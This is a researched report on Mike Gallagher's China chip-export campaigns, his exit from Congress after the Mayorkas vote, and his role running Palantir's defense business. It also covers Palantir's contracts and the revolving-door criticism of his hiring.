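The change went further than the letter's proposal on transfer speed, but no evidence shows that the letter caused it. Leonard and King (2023) reported in *Chipmaker CEOs head to Washington to fight restrictions on selling to China* that the administration was already planning to tighten the rules in mid-July, when the heads of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia were preparing to lobby against the plan. Gallagher said then that he was "alarmed" by chief executives who wanted weaker controls. Four days before he sent the letter, the Taipei Times (2023)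 reported that officials were considering curbs on the chips Nvidia made for China.

Nvidia responded to the new rule with the H20. Its computing score was less than half the A100's, but its fast memory made it useful for running trained AI models.

### The attack on BIS

In late August 2023 Huawei released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with an advanced chip made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. American export controls should have made such a chip very hard to produce. On 6 October Gallagher and Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. In the letter, included in the committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures* (2023), they blamed BIS for weak rules and weak enforcement and accused it of listening more to industry than to Congress.

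They demanded that BIS finish updating the October 7 rules and require a license to provide cloud computing to Chinese companies. They also demanded that the government put full blocking sanctions on Huawei and SMIC, cutting them off from American technology and the US financial system. Their fourth demand concerned companies whose use of American goods BIS could not verify. BIS's own rule required it to move a company to the Entity List, which restricts what the company can buy, if a check was not completed within 60 days. Instead, BIS had just cleared 27 companies that had spent an average of 728 days on the unverified list.

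BIS issued the updated rules 11 days later, though it had been working on them for months. The Biden administration never imposed the blocking sanctions. It did restrict remote access to advanced chips in its final days, but the Trump administration undid the measure.

Gallagher and McCaul overstated their case when they wrote that BIS's lack of resolve had made SMIC "more advanced than any current U.S.-based foundry". That was defensible only for companies that make chips to other firms' designs, since Intel was already making chips of a comparable generation for itself in Arizona and Oregon. Their complaint about the 60-day rule was stronger because it concerned BIS's failure to apply its own rule.

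### Older chips and American investors

On 5 January 2024 Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi wrote a letter about the older kinds of chips used in cars, appliances, medical devices and weapons (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024). They warned that subsidized Chinese factories would flood the market, drive out competitors and leave the United States dependent on Beijing. China had 22 new or expanded plants of one major type planned for 2022–26, against 10 in North America. They asked whether the government could impose "component tariffs", which are duties on Chinese chips inside finished products. An ordinary tariff on chips doesn't cover those imported inside a dishwasher or a car.

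Export controls may have worsened this problem. Chinese firms that could not buy the most advanced machines could still buy older ones, and according to the letter, China accounted for nearly half of recent sales at two big equipment makers, Lam Research and ASML. Gallagher wanted to restrict more of those older machines. Nellis reported that Gallagher planned to discuss this and the danger of dumping with the Semiconductor Industry Association. The Biden administration opened a trade investigation into older Chinese chips in December 2024. A year later the Trump administration found China's practices unfair but set the new tariff at zero until June 2027.

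In January 2024 the Select Committee also asked the heads of Intel, Nvidia and Micron to testify in public, the first time it had sought a hearing with chief executives from any industry, according to Sevastopulo (2024) in *US House China panel calls Intel, Nvidia and Micron heads to testify*. The invitations followed the industry's lobbying the previous summer. The committee chose Micron because China had barred some organizations from buying its chips, according to Broersma in *US House 'Asks Intel, Nvidia, Micron CEOs' To Testify On China*.

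Export Compliance Daily's *China Select Committee Seeks Testimony From 3 Chipmakers* (2024) reported that the committee had not set a date for the hearing. It appears never to have happened. That June, after Gallagher had left, the committee planned a session on semiconductors and other industries. Its witnesses were the historian Chris Miller, a steelworkers' union leader and the head of a drone company, according to Chalfant's *House panel to scrutinize China's semiconductor, drone industries* (2024).

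In February 2024 the committee published *The CCP's Investors* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024), an investigation of five American venture capital firms: GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Walden International. It found that the firms had put at least $3 billion into Chinese technology companies that worked with the military, took part in human rights abuses or strengthened China's chip industry. More than $1.9 billion went to AI companies. Over half of that was Sequoia's investment in ByteDance, so the total for companies with direct military ties was much smaller. The report puts investment in more than 150 chip companies at "more than $1 billion", while the committee's press release (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024) gives a figure of at least $1.2 billion.

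These sums leave out a great deal because the committee examined only five firms and received limited information from them. They also include investments from funds denominated in Chinese currency, so some of the money may not have been American. Several firms said they had invested during a long "era of optimism", and Sequoia noted that when it entered the Chinese market, American policy encouraged business with China. That is a fair defense of the early investments, but it does not cover the more than $35 million that went to a chip company after the US government blacklisted it.

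Three billion dollars is small compared with Beijing's own spending. The January letter mentioned one new state chip fund that aimed to raise $41 billion. But the committee argued that the American firms also supplied expertise, contacts and credibility, and said that Walden had backed SMIC a year after its founding. It recommended banning investment in blacklisted companies and restricting investment across whole sectors, which went beyond an order Biden had signed in August 2023. Congress wrote broader limits on investment into law in December 2025.

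### Have the controls worked?

Chip companies argue that losing Chinese sales deprives them of money for research and gives Chinese customers a reason to develop substitutes. Leonard and King reported in 2023 that China provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue, a quarter of Intel's and more than 60% of Qualcomm's.

Some of the losses have been large. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to TBPN Digest's *Nvidia CEO says company went from 95% China market share to 0%* (2025). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the US government restricted the H20 that April. Beijing contributed to the lost sales by discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20 once Washington allowed it again. But Nvidia has not lacked money for research so far. Its total revenue rose from $27 billion in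 the year to January 2023 to $130 billion two years later, because customers elsewhere wanted more AI chips than it could supply.

The argument about substitutes is harder to settle. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that controls give Chinese chipmakers the high end of the world's largest market, and notes that China's Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips. It concedes that strict controls might make sense if superintelligence were close, but says AI progress has "plateaued". AI has instead advanced quickly since February 2026, which by Brookings' own reasoning strengthens the case for controls.

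David Feith, who worked on technology policy in Trump's National Security Council, made the opposing case in *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. He cited estimates that Huawei would produce advanced computing power equal to between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with an American figure of 6.89 million. Huawei's newest chip still trailed Nvidia's H100 from 2022. He also pointed out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so it hardly needed controls as a reason to seek self-sufficiency in chips.

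The estimates come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors strict controls, but the gap is so wide that even a large error would leave Huawei far behind. Some of Huawei's existing chips may also have been made outside China. John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor as chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said the available evidence suggested that Huawei's flagship chip was made in Taiwan and South Korea, according to the committee's *Moolenaar* (2025). Controls have probably won Huawei customers while denying it the machines it needs to serve them. The most important restriction on those machines, which covers Dutch extreme-ultraviolet lithography, dates from 2019, before the October 7 rules and the Select Committee.

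Smuggling weakens the controls but also suggests that Chinese substitutes are inadequate, since buyers would have less reason to risk buying smuggled chips if Huawei could meet their needs. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power.

Keeping Chinese AI itself behind has proved harder. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap models rivaled American ones. But DeepSeek trained its breakthrough model on H800s, a kind of chip the 2022 rules still allowed, so its success reflects the loophole Gallagher wanted closed more than the rules that closed it. DeepSeek's founder has also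 called chip controls the company's biggest constraint, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), which describes the controls as a "speed bump".

Even so, the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. Chatham House favors adding controls on access to AI models and cloud computing. Gallagher had sought controls on cloud computing in 2023. The evidence supports his view that controls can preserve an American lead in computing power, but it gives less reason to think they can keep China from building powerful AI.

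### Policy and his own statements since 2024

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. It blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia could sell the chip to China in return for a share of the revenue, as a Hudson Institute commentary noted. In December he approved sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The terms included a 25% charge and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. China had received none by April 2026, Feith said, perhaps because Beijing was resisting them too. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits, although Chinese companies had apparently been buying them through foreign subsidiaries. BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that those sales needed a license.

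In June 2026 Feith urged the Senate to pass several bills that would tighten the controls. The Remote Access Security Act would extend them to chips rented through the cloud, closing a gap Gallagher had raised three years earlier. The Chip Security Act would require technical safeguards against smuggling. The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on chip sales into law and make the Commerce Department notify Congress before approving sensitive sales. The MATCH Act would press Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking equipment as tightly as the United States does.

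Gallagher has said little publicly about these decisions since joining Palantir, and he does not appear to have taken a position on the H20 or H200 sales. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, replied to Huang in *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2025. Sankar argued that Beijing sees the competition as zero-sum, but he was not speaking for Gallagher.

Gallagher's own recorded remarks concern the wider AI race with China. On 13 November 2024 he warned against complacency toward China and called AI innovation a "human problem" of attracting talented people to government and industry, according to Axios' *Palantir defense head rejects complacency in AI race with China*. He also said software and AI could automate Pentagon work and free money for more important military needs, which is close to what Palantir sells. On Fox Business, he called the American lead in AI "narrow" and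 discussed how the country could produce more energy, according to a Hudson Institute summary.

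## Why did he leave Congress, and what does he do at Palantir?

### The Mayorkas vote

On 6 February 2024 House Republicans tried to impeach Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, over his handling of the southern border. They lost 214 to 216. Gallagher, Ken Buck of Colorado and Tom McClintock of California opposed impeachment on principle. Blake Moore of Utah switched to "no" at the end so that he could ask for another vote, which only a member of the winning side can do. Some reports therefore count three Republican opponents and others four.

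Gallagher gave his reasons in *The Wall Street Journal*. He called Mayorkas's performance "a disgrace" but argued that incompetence is not one of the "high crimes and misdemeanors" for which the Constitution allows impeachment. The framers had considered "maladministration" as a ground and rejected it. Almost every cabinet secretary leaves some law under-enforced, he wrote, so impeaching Mayorkas on that basis would expose nearly all of them to impeachment, including those in the next Republican administration. He also argued that a replacement would carry out the same Biden policies. He wanted Congress to use its control of spending instead, and to pass a law letting states sue over immigration enforcement. On a second charge, that Mayorkas had defied subpoenas, Gallagher wanted the House to go to court first and was willing to reconsider impeachment if that failed.

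One part of his argument was weaker than he made it sound. The main evidence against Mayorkas was a 2021 memo about which immigrants to detain, which lower courts had found unlawful. Gallagher answered that the Supreme Court had reversed those rulings in 2023, but the Court did so because the states had no standing to sue, and it didn't decide whether the memo was legal. The Heritage Foundation (2024) replied to him in the *Journal* that Mayorkas's conduct was so flagrant that impeaching him would not lead to "perpetual impeachment". That standard would do little to limit impeachments, since each party tends to find the other's conduct flagrant.

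Republicans surrounded Gallagher on the House floor, and Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia shouted at him, according to WPR's *Mike Gallagher one of only 4 Republicans to vote against impeaching Homeland* (2024). Derrick Van Orden, a fellow Wisconsin Republican, said he was "shocked and disgusted". The party chairman in Brown County, which includes Green Bay, asked Gallagher to reconsider, and some prominent figures on the right called for a primary challenge. He did not change his mind. The House impeached Mayorkas a week later by 214 to 213, and the Senate dismissed the charges in April.

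### Why he left

Four days after the first vote, Gallagher announced that he would not run again. In his statement, which Roll Call (2024) published, he said the framers meant citizens to serve "for a season" and that "Congress is no place to grow old". He did not mention Mayorkas.

The timing made it look as if his party had driven him out. Anchorage Daily News' *Rep. Mike Gallagher announces he’ll resign in April* (2024) reported that Gallagher said he had decided to leave "long before" the Mayorkas vote, and that "the main thing" was how badly life in Congress suits a young family. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Increasingly chaotic’* (2024) reported that he had thought all along of serving about eight years, had wondered whether he could do more for the causes he cared about in the private sector, and had told party leaders before the vote that he wanted to leave early.

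Others pointed to the state of the House. Gallagher's allies told Politico that he had become disenchanted after Republicans removed his ally McCarthy as Speaker in October 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *US congressman Mike Gallagher, leading select committee on China and behind TikTok*. Mark Pocan, a Wisconsin Democrat, thought Gallagher left because House Republicans were "unable to govern". Gallagher later mentioned death threats and "swatting", a false emergency call made to send armed police to someone's home. He said he had signed up for that but his family had not, according to The Independent's *Wisconsin congressman Mike Gallagher hints death threats may be behind his early*.

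His account is plausible, although most of it rests on his own word. Four days is a short time to decide to give up a safe seat and a chairmanship. But when he turned down a Senate race in June 2023, he said he planned to run for re-election to the House, so he probably changed his mind in the following eight months. McCarthy lost the speakership about halfway through that period.

### The resignation and the empty seat

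On 22 March Gallagher announced that he would resign on 19 April, but he stayed to vote on 20 April for the foreign aid package that included his TikTok bill. According to his resignation letter, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), he left office at 5 p.m. on 24 April, the day Biden signed the package. The Clerk of the House's *Offices of the Eighth Congressional District of Wisconsin to Remain Open* (2024) gives the date as 25 April, his first full day out of office, but the letter is the better authority.

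Wisconsin law requires a separate special election for a House seat that falls vacant before the second Tuesday in April of an election year (9 April in 2024). If the seat falls vacant in the five weeks after that, voters fill it at the regular August primary and November election.

Gallagher's departure left Republicans with 217 seats, according to Roll Call's *Rep. Mike Gallagher announces plans to leave Congress in April* (2024). If all 213 Democrats opposed a bill, Republicans could lose only one vote, because losing two would produce a tie and defeat it. In NOTUS's *Mike Gallagher Is Leaving a Congress in Chaos*, Van Orden complained about the timing and said he would not have made the same decision. But Gallagher had worked out the date with Republican leaders, who knew it ruled out an election before November.

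Missing the deadline hurt Republicans less than Gallagher's critics suggested. Wisconsin law requires at least 120 days between ordering a special congressional election and holding it. If Gallagher had resigned on 8 April, the seat would still have been empty until August, when the House was in recess, so an earlier election would mainly have given Republicans an extra vote in September. He could have avoided the vacancy entirely by serving until January. The Republican majority grew slightly in June after the party won special elections in California and Ohio. Tony Wied, whom Trump had endorsed, won Gallagher's seat on 5 November.

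### What Palantir sells, and what Gallagher does there

After leaving Congress, Gallagher became an adviser to TitletownTech, a Green Bay venture capital firm set up by the Packers and Microsoft, and a distinguished fellow at the Hudson Institute. His full-time job is at Palantir, where he started in June 2024. The company announced the hire on 22 August, five months after Puck and other outlets first reported he was going there, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir taps former GOP Rep. Mike Gallagher as new defense business head*.

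Armed forces keep information in many separate systems. Satellite pictures may be in one, drone video in another, informants' reports in a third and ammunition records in a fourth. Palantir's software connects to these systems, matches records about the same thing, such as a particular missile launcher, and shows them together. The company's long-standing product for soldiers and intelligence analysts is Gotham.

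Palantir's best-known military product is now the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to identify vehicles and buildings in drone footage using AI. An analyst using Maven sees such objects on a map, checks them, passes one to a commander as a possible target and looks for an available weapon. The attraction is speed, since staff used to do these steps in separate programs and copy the results between them.

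Palantir also makes TITAN, a truck-mounted station that brings data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors to Army units. Palantir was the first software company to be the lead contractor on an Army hardware project of this kind. Two newer products, Warp Speed and ShipOS, track parts and delays in weapons factories and shipyards.

As head of defense, Gallagher leads the business that sells this technology to the United States and its allies. Palantir said only that he would "help lead" the business, according to Defense Daily's *Palantir Hires Former Rep. Mike Gallagher For Defense Business*. He reports to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, whom he met on a panel at a defense conference, according to Bloomberg (2024). Axios' *Palantir hires China hawk Mike Gallagher* reported that his duties include finding contract opportunities and guiding research and development. He succeeded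 Doug Philippone, who had led the unit since 2008 and stayed on as an adviser.

He still appears to hold the post in late 2026. An undated EXIM biography lists him in that role, and there is no sign that Palantir has replaced him.

### His case for changing how the Pentagon buys

Gallagher set out his priorities in Nextgov's *Mike Gallagher talks priorities as Palantir’s new defense business chief*, an interview from the day of the announcement. He wanted to build on TITAN and put "Maven-like capabilities" in all of the military's combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region. He also saw opportunities in space and in the second part of AUKUS, the pact under which Australia, Britain and the United States share advanced military technology.

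Gallagher argues that the United States should buy more military software because it needs to deter China now, and rebuilding its submarine fleet will take many years. Software can reach troops much sooner and help them make better use of the weapons they already have. He compared a military without "advanced algorithmic warfare systems" to an army with conventional weapons facing one with tactical nuclear weapons. That comparison goes too far, because better software can help a commander choose targets but can't replace the missiles needed to hit them. Gallagher himself spent years in Congress warning that the United States had too few missiles.

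He also wants more companies to compete. Many defense startups win money for a prototype and then run out of cash before the Pentagon places a large order, a gap the industry calls the "valley of death". Gallagher said Palantir had opened a path across it over two decades. If Palantir keeps growing, he argued, investors will back other newcomers, and "four or five status-quo-minded" contractors will no longer dominate. He hoped to pair Palantir's software with those contractors' hardware rather than get rid of them.

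Palantir's success has probably encouraged investors, but it could also hurt competition. A military that runs its daily work on one company's software will find it expensive to switch, so Palantir could become as entrenched as the companies Gallagher criticizes.

### The growth of Palantir's defense work

| Date | Customer and product | Value | Gallagher at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Army, TITAN prototypes | $178 million | In Congress |
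| May 2024 | Pentagon, Maven | Up to $480 million | Between jobs |
| May 2025 | Pentagon, Maven (ceiling raised) | Up to about $1.3 billion in total | At Palantir |
| July 2025 | Army, agreement covering its Palantir software | Up to $10 billion over ten years | At Palantir |
| December 2025 | Navy, ShipOS | Up to $448 million | At Palantir |
| August 2026 | Pentagon, unspecified services | Up to $243.9 million through March 2027 | At Palantir |

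Most of these figures are ceilings. The Army's agreement combined 75 existing contracts into one and lets the Army spend up to $10 billion, but does not require it to. Palantir's actual revenue from the US government, including civilian agencies, rose from about $1.2 billion in 2024 to nearly $1.9 billion in 2025. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to give more of its people access to Maven.

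The last award in the table comes from a one-page memo, "Funding Palantir", which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued on 4 August 2026. Feinberg wrote that Palantir was helping the Pentagon and its main contractors understand delays in making and maintaining critical munitions. He told officials to fund the company's services through March 2027 and to look for ways to continue until the end of 2028. Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* that he did not name the products or say where the money would come from. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that he also gave no justification in the memo for skipping competitive bids.

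A Pentagon official told Vincent that such memos were "standard practice" and "not exclusive to any single vendor", but declined to give an example involving another company. Two sources told Vincent that the memo came out of Business Operators for National Defense, a program that places private-sector executives inside the military's buying process. The arrangement may be a sensible way to find bottlenecks in munitions factories. But without a bidding process or published justification, outsiders can't tell whether another company could do the work better or more cheaply.

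It is hard to say how much of this growth is due to Gallagher. Palantir had won TITAN and the first big Maven contract before he started. The company also has other connections to the Trump administration. Its co-founder Peter Thiel is a longtime mentor to Vice President JD Vance, and after the 2024 election it hired a lobbying firm with ties to Trump. Gallagher's documented work consists mostly of interviews and public appearances. In November 2024 he called Pete Hegseth a "patriot" the day after Trump named Hegseth as his choice for defense secretary. That month he and Sankar also offered ideas to the incoming national security team at a Hudson Institute event. No public account appears to show Gallagher negotiating any of the awards in the table, although finding such business is part of his job.

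### The revolving-door dispute

William Hartung, who studies the arms industry, made the fullest case against the move in Common Dreams' *Palantir’s Latest Hire Is a Particularly Egregious Turn of the Revolving Door*. Beyond the concern about favors, he thought Palantir wanted to shape national security policy itself and had hired someone who already shared its views on China. Karp had said that the United States would "very likely" fight China, Russia and Iran, and that the right policy was to scare its adversaries. Gallagher had called for defense spending of up to 5% of GDP, which by Hartung's figures would mean a basic Pentagon budget of more than $1.2 trillion. Hartung warned that this would lead to an arms race and make war more likely, and he feared that automated targeting would make mass killing harder to prevent. By November 2026 Palantir was emphasizing the protection of civilians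 in its pitch to Washington, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

The Tech Transparency Project, which investigates large technology companies, reported in *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) that Gallagher was one of many people Palantir had hired from the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress. Many of these hires were China hawks, whose warnings support the case for buying Palantir's products. The group also found that Palantir had spent more on lobbying in one quarter than Northrop Grumman, a much larger contractor. Palantir did not respond to the group's request for comment.

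There is no public evidence that Gallagher steered a contract to Palantir or changed a position to get the job. He could have helped the company while in Congress, since he chaired the subcommittee that oversaw the military's software and AI and worked to make it easier for newer companies to win contracts. His campaign against TikTok was also popular at Palantir. After the House vote, Palantir executive Jacob Helberg urged people to fund challengers to members who had voted no, according to a *Rolling Stone* story excerpted by the blog Joe.My.God. (2024). But Palantir does not compete with TikTok and had little to gain directly from a ban, and Gallagher had held his views on China since at least 2019. His record fits Hartung's argument better than it fits bribery, because he already agreed with Palantir and the company had no need to change his mind.

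The timing raises the question of whether Gallagher had a conflict of interest while still in office. Nobody has said publicly when he and Palantir began to discuss a job, but the press was reporting the move in March 2024, and he stayed in the House until 24 April. Between those reports and his departure, *Foreign Affairs* published his call for much higher defense spending, and he voted for an aid package that included Ukraine, where Palantir's software was already in use.

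House rules required a member to notify the Ethics Committee within three business days of starting to negotiate a private job. The member also had to stay out of "any matter" that involved a conflict of interest with the prospective employer, or the appearance of one, and tell the committee in writing, according to the House Ethics Committee's *The 2024 Outside Earned Income Limit and Salaries Triggering the Financial Disclosure* (2024). A vote on aid to three countries might not count as such a matter, since hundreds of companies stood to gain from it.

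The watchdog group Public Citizen has pointed out that members send the notice of job talks to the committee, not to the Clerk of the House, who keeps the public filings. The notice becomes public only if the member steps back from a matter because of the talks. Press accounts of Gallagher's move do not report whether he filed a notice or recused himself from anything. He may have followed the rules exactly without the public learning of it.

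Federal law barred Gallagher from lobbying Congress for a year after he left; senators must wait two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel*. Until 24 April 2025, he could not contact members or their staff on Palantir's behalf to seek official action. He could still advise colleagues who did the lobbying, and he could approach the Pentagon from his first day, because the ban on former House members does not cover the executive branch. His job is to sell to the Pentagon, so the law barely restricted it. A Pentagon official who had awarded Palantir a contract worth more than $10 million would have had to wait a year before accepting pay from the company, but no such rule applies to a congressman who oversaw the program.

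Critics seized on Gallagher's remark in the Nextgov interview that he hoped to "leverage the network that I built for a decade" at Palantir. Responsible Statecraft's *Ex-Rep.Gallagher psyched to 'leverage my network' for Palantir* took this as an open admission that he would trade on his government contacts. The interviewer had asked how he would work with startups, investors and newer defense companies, so he may have mainly meant those people. But he had met them as a legislator who helped decide how the Pentagon spends its money, and he was now offering those relationships to a company that wanted Pentagon money.

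Gallagher presents the job as a continuation of his service in the Marines and in Congress, with the aim of "preventing World War III". He says that all his national security work in the House was bipartisan. Karp praised him for having "helped to shape US policy towards our adversaries", and Hartung objected to the hire for much the same reason.
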